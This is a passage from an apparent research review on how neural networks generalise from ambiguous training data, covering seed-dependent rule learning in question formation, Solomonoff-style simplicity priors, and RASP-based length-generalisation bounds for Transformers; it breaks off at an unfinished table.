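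The number of different sentence structures mattered as well as the kind. Qin and colleagues made all the copied sentences centre-embedded and varied the number of distinct syntax trees, meaning sentence patterns regardless of vocabulary. With fewer than five patterns, training stabilised without the networks learning a general rule. A network that had copied only one pattern used the hierarchical rule on test sentences similar to it and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 patterns training was unstable, and with 50 or more the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. When 99 per cent of the copied sentences were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1 per cent led the networks to learn the linear rule instead. Variety thus helps a network learn a general rule, but the main type of sentence determines which rule it learns.

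Mixed data also made the outcome depend more on the seed. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in accuracy from one test to the next. Networks with small changes finished at 0 or 100 per cent accuracy, whatever the mixture, while those with large changes tended to finish in between. Balanced mixtures produced more of these unstable runs. Training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions were steady in all the runs, so a developer could not have used them to detect that a network was switching between rules.

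### One average, two clusters

An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained Transformers on question formation with 80 seeds for each configuration. When they raised the share of centre-embedded sentences among the copied ones to 10 per cent, the average score on the test sentences jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent, but individual networks scored either 0 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. Some networks still learned the linear rule even when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded.

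Model size changed how the scores were distributed. When 90 per cent of the sentences were centre-embedded, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70 per cent, and few reached 100. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these networks were too small to learn either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0. The larger networks were thus more likely to follow one rule consistently, but that rule could still be the wrong one for English.

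An average of 70 per cent could describe 80 networks that each get 70 per cent of the questions right, or 56 perfect networks and 24 that always fail. An average over a few seeds is also unreliable. If three runs in four learn the hierarchical rule, a typical five-seed experiment has a 24 per cent chance that all five runs learn it and a 10 per cent chance that most do not. The five-seed averages of Ahuja and colleagues are therefore rough estimates of how often each objective leads to the hierarchical rule.

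Zhao and colleagues also found the clusters in the loss on the test sentences, where a statistical test rejected a single peak, so the clusters aren't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. They saw something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small released language model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each time on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the models split into two groups. One group scored near 0 per cent on a multiple-choice exam because its models didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The training loss of the 80 models still formed one smooth peak.

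Networks can also follow a rule that doesn't fit the training data. Li and colleagues trained 30 one-layer Transformers without weight decay on their strings of parentheses. On the OOD strings, 18 of the networks accepted a string exactly when it began with an opening parenthesis. This rule mislabels half of the training strings that should be labelled false, yet these networks labelled almost all new strings from the training distribution correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the shortcut early and later suppressed it only on familiar strings. They also found that the initial parameters and the order of the training data mattered about equally, and that changing either could shift the OOD score by more than 90 points.

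### Both rules in one network

The swings within a single run suggest that a network can contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues looked for them by pruning, that is, switching off parts of a trained network. Their Transformer had 48 attention heads, and a search procedure chose which to keep, leaving all other parameters unchanged. One search rewarded correct answers on 100 test sentences. Another rewarded good predictions on the training data but penalised them on the test sentences.

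After 15,000 training steps, the whole network chose the main auxiliary in 30 per cent of the test sentences. One subset of its heads chose it in all of them. Another subset never chose it, but was still perfect on the training distribution. A subset that followed the linear rule appeared after about 6,000 steps, and one that followed the hierarchical rule appeared after about 9,000, when the whole network scored only 5 per cent. Both remained for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

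A search that uses test sentences might create the behaviour instead of finding it, since 48 heads allow an enormous number of subsets. Ahuja and colleagues ran the same searches on untrained networks and found neither rule. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the network learned that rule quickly, and no search found a subset that followed the linear rule, even after they tried 128 settings. This is the best evidence that ambiguous data lead a network to keep both rules. It is incomplete, because the searches found neither rule in transformers with one head per layer, even though these averaged 70 per cent on the test sentences.

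Li and colleagues asked whether a network's internal activity on ordinary data reveals which rule it will follow. In the parentheses task, they looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where a string breaks the nesting rule from those where it doesn't. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the OOD strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, 32 per cent of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head. In networks trained to form questions, heads that attend to the main auxiliary also predicted the hierarchical rule, though less precisely. These heads don't necessarily cause the behaviour they predict. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend evenly to every earlier position, many of the parentheses networks followed the nesting rule more closely.

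### Ordinary text

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, point out that most positive results on question formation come from synthetic data. Real text is not fully ambiguous. They estimate that direct evidence for the hierarchical rule makes up 0.22 per cent of their own collection of transcribed speech and simple writing. Networks they trained on 10 million words of such text did better than chance on a set of four grammatical phenomena, including question formation, but learned less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew.

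Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, made Wikipedia text ambiguous between two rules for subject-verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", while a linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "donkey". They removed sentences with another noun between subject and verb, as well as deeply nested ones, and trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the rest. On pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence, the networks gave the correct one the higher probability in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

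Networks trained first on English text with many of the missing sentences restored, and then on the ambiguous text, reached 61 per cent. Training first on German gave a gain of under 2 points, and on Japanese about half a point. So unlike the synthetic tasks, ordinary text without the decisive sentences seems to leave these networks with hardly any preference between the two rules. These figures are averages over seeds, though, and could hide clusters.

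### Which grammar explains the data best?

Ahuja and colleagues also suggest why language models tend towards the hierarchical rule. For a single verb, this rule looks more complicated than "agree with the nearest noun", but a grammar for whole sentences may be shorter if it is hierarchical. They tested this with a Bayesian comparison, which scores each grammar using a prior and a likelihood. The prior rewards grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the likelihood measures how well a grammar fits the data. The data were sentence types, such as determiner, singular noun, verb, that fit both agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun.

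| Grammar | Log-prior, 120 types | Log-likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all the sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the best total. It fits slightly worse than the linear one but is much shorter, with 38 rules against 63. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any order has the best total because there is too little data to justify a more detailed one. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences made from the 120 types almost always chose the verb that agrees with the subject. Those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time, so they had no preference between the rules. These results didn't depend on how strongly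 the prior favoured short grammars.

The match is suggestive, but it depends on two datasets and on the choice of how to count sentences. Ahuja and colleagues count each sentence type once, so that the comparison concerns structure and not frequency. The networks saw each of the 120 types about 400 times. If every repetition counted as evidence, the linear grammar's 23-nat advantage in fit would outweigh its 252-nat disadvantage after 11 repetitions, and after 400 the list of memorised types would score better than both. The explanation therefore needs a reason why a network would treat repeats of a sentence type as one piece of evidence. The match on 12 types is also loose. A network that allowed any word order would fit its training data badly, so the Transformers resemble the winning grammar only in having no preference.

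Qin and colleagues raise a different objection, that the comparison doesn't explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late or why the learned rule varies across seeds. The comparison selects one grammar for each dataset, but networks trained on the same ambiguous data can learn opposite rules.

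## Does a preference for simple explanations account for what networks do?

Ahuja and colleagues scored four grammars on how short they were and how well they fitted the data. Mészáros and colleagues extend this idea to every computable explanation, and use it to define how an ideal predictor should continue a prompt like bbaab. They also ask whether trained networks show the same preference for simple explanations. The two questions need separate answers, because a predictor can be a good ideal even if no network resembles it, and a network can favour simple rules for reasons unrelated to sound inference.

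### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and halts. A million repetitions of ab have a low K, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because the program has to contain nearly the whole list. The programs run on a universal machine, an abstract computer that can run every program, and choosing this machine is much like choosing a programming language. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the numbers 2^(−length) for all programs add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities.

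In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used these numbers to define a prior, which gives every string a probability before any data arrive. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that a follows x is then M(xa) / M(x). Short programs contribute most to the sum, so the prediction leans towards whatever the shortest programs that reproduce x print next.

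The predictor is also a weighted average, or mixture, of all distributions that a program can approximate from below, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*. If one distribution in the mixture has weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that this distribution gives it. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that distribution's by at most −log₂ w bits, which is the predictor's main guarantee. For a weight of 1/8 this is 3 bits, however long the sequence is. If a computable source produces the sequence, the mixture's predictions converge to the source's own with probability one. The weights affect only how long this takes, so statisticians say the prior washes out.

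### A predictor for impossible prompts

Solomonoff's prior gives every finite string some probability, so no prompt is impossible under it. But it applies to a single sequence, so the training data and the prompt have to be joined together. The prompt bbaab would then count as evidence about the source, and every explanation that rules out this prompt, including the correct one, would lose all its weight.

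In the story of Bob, Charlie and Alice, Charlie altered the sequence that Alice has to continue, so it tells her nothing about Bob's model. She should learn about that model from Bob's own sequences and only then apply what she has learned to the prompt. Mészáros and colleagues build this into the predictor with two changes. The weights depend on the training set D and not on the prompt. Each explanation is also a list of next-token distributions, one for every prompt, because a distribution over whole sequences leaves the answer to an impossible prompt undefined. The prediction is

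P(next token | prompt, D) = Σᵢ wᵢ(D) · pᵢ(next token | prompt)

where each weight wᵢ(D) is proportional to 2^(−K(pᵢ)) · pᵢ(D). Here pᵢ(D) is the probability that list i gives to the training data, and K(pᵢ) is the length of the shortest program that can approximate the whole list. (The published formula divides the weights by the source's probability of D instead of by their sum, but this doesn't affect the ratio between any two of them.)

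### Why the data never settle the matter

The odds between two lists are the product of two ratios, one from the prior and one from the data:

w_A(D) / w_B(D) = 2^(K(B) − K(A)) · p_A(D) / p_B(D)

Program A balances the letters and program B only adds b's, but both match the source after every prefix it can produce. They therefore give any training set the same probability, so the second ratio is always 1. If A is three bits shorter than B, the odds in favour of A are 2³, or 8 to 1, before training and after any amount of data.

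The table contrasts this with two lists that give the training data different probabilities. The source again emits ab, aabb and aaabbb with equal probability, and the rival list also allows aaaabbbb. The rival starts with a three-bit advantage, but each training string multiplies the odds in favour of the correct list by 4/3.

| Training strings | Correct list against the rival | Program A against program B |
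|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | 8 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.2 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 100 | 390 billion to 1 | 8 to 1 |

If the mixture contained only A and B, it would continue bbaab with an a with probability 8/9 and stop with probability 1/9. Greedy decoding would then always follow A. Sampling would be less reliable, because the mixture weights stay the same as the completion grows, so each new token brings another 1/9 chance of stopping early. For the prompt b⁸, the chance of sampling all eight a's that A requires is (8/9)⁸, or 39 per cent.

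Mészáros and colleagues recognise that their predictor depends on the prior even with unlimited data, and choose the weights 2^(−K) to encode Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. The convergence theorem can't justify this choice. As Sterkenburg points out, Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it gives every candidate some weight, and it isn't clear what the preference for simplicity adds. Any positive weights would work where the theorem holds. After an impossible prompt, the answer depends on the weights, but the theorem doesn't apply. Favouring short programs must then be justified by Occam's razor itself, or by an assumption that sources like Bob's model tend to be simple.

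### Which program is shorter?

It is far from clear that A is the simpler program. If x is the text so far and already contains a b, the two methods can be written in Python as

```
A:  while x.count('a') != x.count('b'): x += min('ab', key=x.count)
B:  while x.count('a') > x.count('b'): x += 'b'
```

B is 20 characters shorter than A, so someone who preferred short Python programs would choose B, which stops immediately on bbaab and breaks R1. In a language with a built-in command for adding the scarcer letter, A could be shorter.

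In Solomonoff's theory, the ideal answer to bbaab depends on the choice of universal machine. The theory's standard argument for why this choice matters little is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program. Two machines' values of K therefore differ by at most a constant, whatever the object, and the data ordinarily outweigh this constant in the end. But the data never outweigh it when the choice is between A and B, and Sterkenburg notes that changing the machine can change K for a given object by any amount.

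Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland propose a remedy in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which Musat summarises in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) as favouring programs that are short given access to all existing information. This narrows the choice of machine, but it would have to do so very precisely to separate two programs as similar as A and B.

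The predictor is also uncomputable, and no algorithm can find K for every string. Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor lose its guarantee of learning every computable sequence. For any computable predictor of bits, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg adds that any prediction method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and some limit on running time. Saying that a neural network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore means little without specifying the machine.

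Mészáros and colleagues accept that nobody can run their predictor and offer it as a guide for building and judging real models. They conjecture that a computable approximation would extrapolate rules better than current networks, but leave testing this for later. As related work, they cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on the output of random programs.

### What networks learn first on aⁿbⁿ

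To see whether real networks prefer simple rules, Mészáros and colleagues followed a Transformer as it learned aⁿbⁿ. At intervals they computed the probability it gave to each of the 256 eight-letter strings followed by the end marker. They grouped the strings by which rules they obey. Only a⁴b⁴ obeys both, 69 strings obey R1 alone, 8 obey R2 alone and 178 obey neither.

The probabilities were roughly even at the start. After 600 passes through the training data the network favoured strings that obey R2, and by 9,700 passes a⁴b⁴ had almost all the probability. Mészáros and colleagues argue that R2 is the simpler rule because putting a's before b's takes less computation than matching their numbers. They say their ideal predictor would also learn R2 first and then narrow it down to the full language. They repeated the measurement for an LSTM and Mamba, with one run of each.

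| Network | Before training | During training | Average R1 score on OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | roughly even | R2 first, then the full language | 65.7% |
| LSTM | little probability on strings that obey either rule | R2 first, the full language soon after | 37.6% |
| Mamba | most probability on strings that obey R2 | the full language consistently after 3,000 passes | 29.6% |

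Mamba's case is weak evidence about learning, because it favoured R2 before it had seen any data.

Networks may also learn R2 first because of its effect on the loss. The minimum loss is 4.85 nats per string. A model that had learned only R2, and treated the numbers of a's and b's as independent draws between 1 and 128, would have a loss of 9.7 nats. A model that had learned only R1, and spread its probability evenly over the balanced strings of each length, would have a loss of about 92 nats. Learning the order of the letters removes most of the loss, so any procedure that reduces the loss quickly will probably learn R2 first, with or without a preference for simple rules.

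The comparison with the ideal predictor has another flaw. The predictor's answer changes when new data arrive, whereas the network is trained on the same 128 strings in every pass. A model that uses only R2 needs 7 more bits to encode each string than a model of the full language, or 896 bits for all 128. The ideal predictor would prefer R2 only if the program for the full language were more than 896 bits longer, and counting letters takes far less code than that. It would therefore prefer the full language from the first pass, while the network still favoured R2 after 600 passes.

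The order in which a network learns rules is also a poor guide to its behaviour on OOD prompts. The Transformer and the LSTM both went through a stage of favouring R2, yet their average R1 scores differ by 28 points. If an early preference for R2 did carry over to bbaab, it would count against A, which, unlike B, has to write an a after a b.

### Evidence for a simplicity bias

Many other experiments suggest that neural networks favour simple solutions. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines simplicity bias as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. It cites evidence that Transformers learn interactions between a few inputs before interactions between many.

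Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make the idea quantitative. They treat a network as a compressor that has to pay for describing a model and then for describing the data with its help. If L is the cost of a model in bits, and D its average excess loss per example, the total for N examples is L + N · D, apart from a term that is the same for all models. A costlier model 2 overtakes a cheaper model 1 when

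N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Experiments tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. In one version of the task, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the number of training examples grew. In another, each picture also carried a small watermark that predicted the label well but took many examples to learn, and networks switched from shape to the watermark as the data grew. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

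The formula also applies to the choice between A and B. Both have zero excess loss, so the denominator is zero and the network keeps the simpler program however much data it sees. Marty and colleagues measure complexity by how many examples the network needs before it predicts well, so the network itself replaces the universal machine. This avoids an arbitrary choice of machine, but a rule can then be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

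Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attribute the bias toward simple functions to the architecture. They repeatedly drew a network's parameters at random and recorded which yes-or-no function of its input bits it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, which they estimated with a standard compression algorithm. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and this bias exactly cancels that growth. Combined with how well each function fits the data, the bias accurately predicted which functions trained networks compute. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating a prior that matches one compression program as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. He thinks the result identifies one particular inductive bias, and that the useful question is which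 kinds of data suit it.

Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2023 that even randomly initialised language models favour low-complexity sequences, and Mészáros and colleagues cite this in support of their account.

Training can add its own bias through weight decay. Musat studied Transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. The smallest total weight that can compute a function of complexity K, measured in these steps, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. The logarithm appears because a weight's position among the other weights stores many more bits than its value. With a suitable penalty on weight size, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the best single explanation under Solomonoff's prior.

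Musat's theorem is about the best solution and doesn't establish whether training finds it. Musat also found that random weights in very wide networks of this kind are unlikely to reproduce the prior as a whole. The theorem holds in the limit of large K, so it can't settle a difference of three bits. Raising K from 1,000 to 1,003 raises K / log₂ K only from 100.3 to 100.6.

### Do networks choose the shortest program?

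The idea that networks prefer simple explanations is too vague to predict how a network will continue bbaab. The more specific claim that networks act like the ideal predictor makes predictions, but several fail in the experiments with aⁿbⁿ.

The ideal predictor gives a single answer for a given dataset and machine, but networks trained on the same 128 strings give different answers depending on architecture and seed. Each training run might instead draw a single program at random according to its weight. If A had odds of 8 to 1 over everything else, about 18 of the 20 ordinary Transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained would then have scored 100 per cent on R1, but the best scored 62.9 per cent. If B had those odds instead, most would have scored exactly 62.9 per cent, but the average was 43.7 per cent. These networks follow neither program, and nobody has described the rule they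 follow. The LSTMs came closer to the minimum loss and scored even lower.

Parity is an even clearer mismatch. A program that tracks it takes one line in most languages, so parity has low Kolmogorov complexity on any ordinary machine. Transformers still seldom learn it, whereas LSTMs often do. Transformers therefore don't prefer short programs in general.

A defender of the account could reply that each architecture has its own universal machine. Marty and colleagues' method could test this by training the same architecture on A's completions and on B's, counting how many examples it needs for each, and checking whether the completions that need fewer examples match what it produces after ordinary training. Unless something like this is measured in advance, the reply only restates that architectures differ.

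*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* makes a similar claim about large language models. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) argues that Transformers and Solomonoff induction are not mathematically equivalent in general, because Solomonoff induction averages over programs while a Transformer learns a finite set of vector transformations.

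Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested the claim in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They asked 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters to predict digits that short programs had generated, and compared each model's loss with that of a simple statistical code that estimates probabilities by counting. A mixture that includes this code with weight w can trail it by at most −log₂ w bits, which is 3.32 bits for a weight of 0.10. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

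The researchers chose the weight of 0.10, and a mixture may give the code much less. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind the code, which would fit a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Others kept falling further behind, which no mixture that includes the code could do indefinitely. So the evidence is strong that most of these models are not such mixtures, but inconclusive for a few.

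### Huszár's proposed test

Huszár's note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, contains a more direct test of the simplicity account. It proposes to choose a very simple programming language, draw programs at random, and keep those that provably complete every valid prefix of aⁿbⁿ. Each surviving program gets a score, the fraction of OOD prompts on which its completed string satisfies at least one of the two rules. Huszár expects two results:

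- Shorter programs will have higher scores.
- A mixture of the programs, with weight 2^(−l) for a program of length l, will make predictions similar to those of a Transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ.

The expectation about length is only about programs, so it could hold even if networks behaved quite differently. The Python versions of A and B do not fit it, though two programs are little evidence. Huszár's score is slightly more lenient than the usual R1 score. For example, a program that stops immediately on a³b⁵, which has too many b's but no a after a b, satisfies R2 and passes. Under Huszár's score, B passes 162 of the 251 prompts instead of 158, and A still passes all of them.

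The test loss determines how often a program should write each valid completion, but the contract doesn't, so the mixture is best compared with a Transformer on prompts that already contain a `b`. Sampling could also be slow, because if a program of l bits appears with probability 2^(−l), a correct program of 40 bits turns up about once in a trillion draws.

The note contains no results, and no one seems to have published a run of the test. The closest work is another experiment by Zenil and colleagues. They built a small language of 11,250 programs that print binary sequences and picked 48 of the programs as targets. Each predictor was given the first 16 bits of a target's output and had to predict the next 64.

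| Predictor | Accuracy on the next 64 bits |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all programs that fit the first 16 bits | 74.8% |
| Programs weighted by 2^(−length) | 65.4% |
| Small Transformer | 54.4% |

Weighting programs by length did worse than weighting them equally. This may be because the researchers took 12 targets from each of four families, so a short program was not necessarily more likely to be the right one. The Transformer is a weak stand-in for the one in Huszár's proposal, because it trained only on the 16 bits and scored barely better than guessing. The experiment also has no rules to break and no impossible prompts.

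## Can training data and a simplicity preference together fix behaviour on longer inputs?

The training strings of aⁿbⁿ stop at length 256, so none of them has more than 128 a's. A prompt of 129 a's and one b therefore has probability zero, just like bbaab, so the test loss doesn't determine a model's answer to it. A network could learn to match the number of b's to the number of a's for every n, or only up to n = 128, and the loss would be the same.

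Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in the training data. Researchers have proved theorems about it, because a preference for simple functions can determine some of the behaviour that the training data leave open. The capped rule needs an extra number, 128, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose the uncapped rule. Proofs require an exact measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and depends on the choice of machine, so researchers have turned to small programming languages that describe what a Transformer can compute.

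### Programs that a Transformer can run

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, the first of these languages, in 2021. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a small subset of Python. A program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. Some lines change each element separately or combine elements at the same position in different sequences. Others imitate attention by selecting, for each position, the earlier positions that pass some test and averaging their values. Programs have no loops because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers.

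C-RASP, or counting RASP, is a variant from 2024 that looks back only by counting. Each line computes a number or a yes-or-no value for every position i. A line can count the positions up to i at which an earlier line is true, and it can add, subtract and compare such counts. The value of the last line at the end of the string decides whether the program accepts it. Five lines, each short for a few basic operations, are enough for aⁿbⁿ:

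```
A(i)      = number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a
B(i)      = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b
late(i)   = position i holds an a, and B(i) ≥ 1
L(i)      = number of positions j ≤ i where late(j) is true
accept(i) = A(i) equals B(i), and L(i) = 0
```

The last line is the conjunction of R1 and R2. On the string aabba, the program computes these values:

| Line | a | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
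| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| late | no | no | no | no | yes |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| accept | no | no | no | yes | no |

The program for aⁿbⁿ accepts aabb and rejects aabba. It works unchanged on strings of any length, so a Transformer that implemented it would generalise to longer strings. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) gives aⁿbⁿ as an example of a language that Transformers learn easily because its program is small. However, the paper's theorem covers only new strings from the training distribution.

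### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a Transformer trained to near-optimal performance is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single Transformer with fixed weights can solve the task at every length.
- Someone can write the solution in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP. It uses only small integers, and it can compare positions or step to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic on them.
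- No shorter RASP-L program fits the training data but gives different answers elsewhere.

The idea behind the conjecture is that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. Such a learner resembles the Solomonoff-style predictor, except that its programs are written in a language suited to Transformers.

They tested the conjecture on seven tasks. Four have short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeats. Networks trained to count over sequences of up to 50 tokens were almost perfect at 100 tokens. The networks failed on longer inputs in the other three tasks: addition, parity, and copying a sequence with repeats. For addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

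The conjecture also suggested how to repair a failure. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order and adding position markers gave addition a simpler program. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers correctly, even when the carry ran through the whole number. The range of lengths in the training data also mattered, as networks that learned to count from sequences of a single length didn't generalise at all.

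*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a large Transformer with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically. A short program may exist but not be easy for training to find. Zhou and colleagues offered the conjecture as a tool for prediction and didn't claim that the trained weights resemble the program's.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, this learner picks a Transformer with room for n tokens that matches the true function on all inputs up to length n/2, favouring those with few layers and heads, low numerical precision and small weights. If the true function is a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n the chosen Transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. The theorem gives no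 bound on how large n must be.

### How long must the training strings be?

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for a specific training length that would be enough to fix behaviour on longer inputs. Their learner receives every string up to length N, each labelled by whether it belongs to the language, and returns the least complex function that agrees with all the labels. The complexity measure is fixed in advance, and only finitely many programs may have complexity below any given level.

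Suppose the true function has complexity at most c, and the training data covers every string up to length N. If two functions of at most that complexity agree on all of these strings, any learner will be wrong for at least one of them. If every pair of such functions disagrees on at least one of these strings, only the true one among them fits the data. A learner that prefers simpler functions will then return it, since any function it preferred would also have complexity at most c and so would not fit the data. The training length needed is therefore the smallest N at which every pair disagrees, and no learner can guarantee success with a shorter one.

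The rules "more than half of the digits are 1" and "more than 51 per cent of the digits are 1" agree on every string of up to 50 digits. They first disagree on strings of 51 digits with 26 ones, where 50.98 per cent of the digits are 1. A learner that has seen only strings of up to 50 digits will choose the first rule because it is simpler, and if the second is true, it will be wrong about infinitely many longer strings.

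Both rules belong to the smaller of the two C-RASP classes that Chen and colleagues study. A program in this class accepts a string of length n if

a · (number of 1s) − b · n − d > 0

where a, b and d are integers and a is positive. T is the largest of the three in absolute value, and it measures how precise the rule is. "More than half" has a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, so T is 2. The 51 per cent rule has a = 100 and b = 51, so T is 100. Strings of length of order T² are always enough to identify a program in this class.

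Programs in the larger class have two layers. The first has K heads, and at every position each head checks whether the share of 1s so far exceeds its own threshold. The second layer takes a weighted sum of how often each head's check was true and compares it with a multiple of the string's length. T is now the largest integer in any of the thresholds and weights. The sufficient length is T^O(K), or T raised to a power that grows at most in proportion to K. With T = 10 and K = 5, even T^K is 100,000. Chen and colleagues have not proved that strings this long are necessary, but they suspect so when K is small compared with T.

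For finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory, the bound is much smaller: strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough when the true automaton has c states. Parity needs two states, so the learner can identify it from the seven strings of at most two letters. Transformers seldom learn parity even from far more data, so their simplicity bias evidently isn't a preference for fewer states. A theorem of this kind is informative about a network only if the theorem's complexity measure matches the network's bias.

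### Why C-RASP has no general bound

Chen and colleagues also prove that a computable bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs accept the same strings. One direction is simple to show. If the bound is computable, an algorithm can run both programs on every string up to that length, and if they never disagree, they accept the same strings. No algorithm can decide whether any two context-free grammars generate the same strings, so context-free grammars have no computable bound.

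In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (March 2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that C-RASP has no computable bound on the input length needed to tell two programs apart, even when the programs have only two layers. They proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given program accepts at least one string. A computable bound would provide such an algorithm, because testing every string up to the bound would show whether the program differs from one that rejects everything.

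To show that it has none, they translate equations into programs. For x · y = z, they write a C-RASP program that accepts only strings in which the numbers of x's, y's and z's solve the equation. One such string, for 2 · 3 = 6, is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

where the spaces are only for reading, and the capitals are extra letters that help with the counting. By comparing counts, the program checks that each block of z's is as long as the opening run of x's. Polynomial equations with integer coefficients break down into steps of this kind, and the combined program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, which was the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

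For programs of any given size, a sufficient length still exists, because there are only finitely many of them to tell apart. But this length grows with program size faster than any computable function. That is the worst case for each size, so a particular program, such as the one for aⁿbⁿ, may differ from all its simpler alternatives on quite short strings.

This is consistent with the bound of T^O(K), because Chen and colleagues' two-layer class is narrower. Its programs can't use fixed constants, like the 4 in "at most four more a's than b's", so they can't recognise nested brackets of limited depth.

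Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also found a large class with a bound. Programs in C-RASP₊, the positive fragment, can't subtract one count from another, so they can only check counts against fixed numbers. This class is equivalent to Transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention. Strings of length exponential in the program's size are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. For example, the program "exactly 1,000,000 a's" needs 20 binary digits to store its number, but if a is the only letter, the only string it accepts is a million letters long. The language aⁿbⁿ is outside this class because R1 compares two counts that have no upper limit.

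*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026) measures strings by their compressed length, writing a repeated block once with the number of repeats, so a string of a million a's has a short compressed form. For C-RASP₊ and for C-RASP programs of depth one, any two programs that differ disagree on some string whose compressed form is only polynomially long. A learner therefore needs only the strings with short compressed forms. The number of these strings is exponential in the size of the program, whereas the earlier bound on the number of training strings was doubly exponential.

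This helps to explain why Transformers fail to generalise on a version of parity that allows at most 50 a's, even though the task is in C-RASP. A program can solve it by listing the even numbers from 0 to 50, but the list gets longer as the limit rises, so the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially with the limit. A program that checks for more than 50 a's only has to store one number, and its bound grows polynomially. Transformers generalise well on that task. But these are upper bounds, so they don't prove that bounded parity needs so many strings.

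| Class of true functions | What measures complexity | Length of training strings |
|---|---|---|
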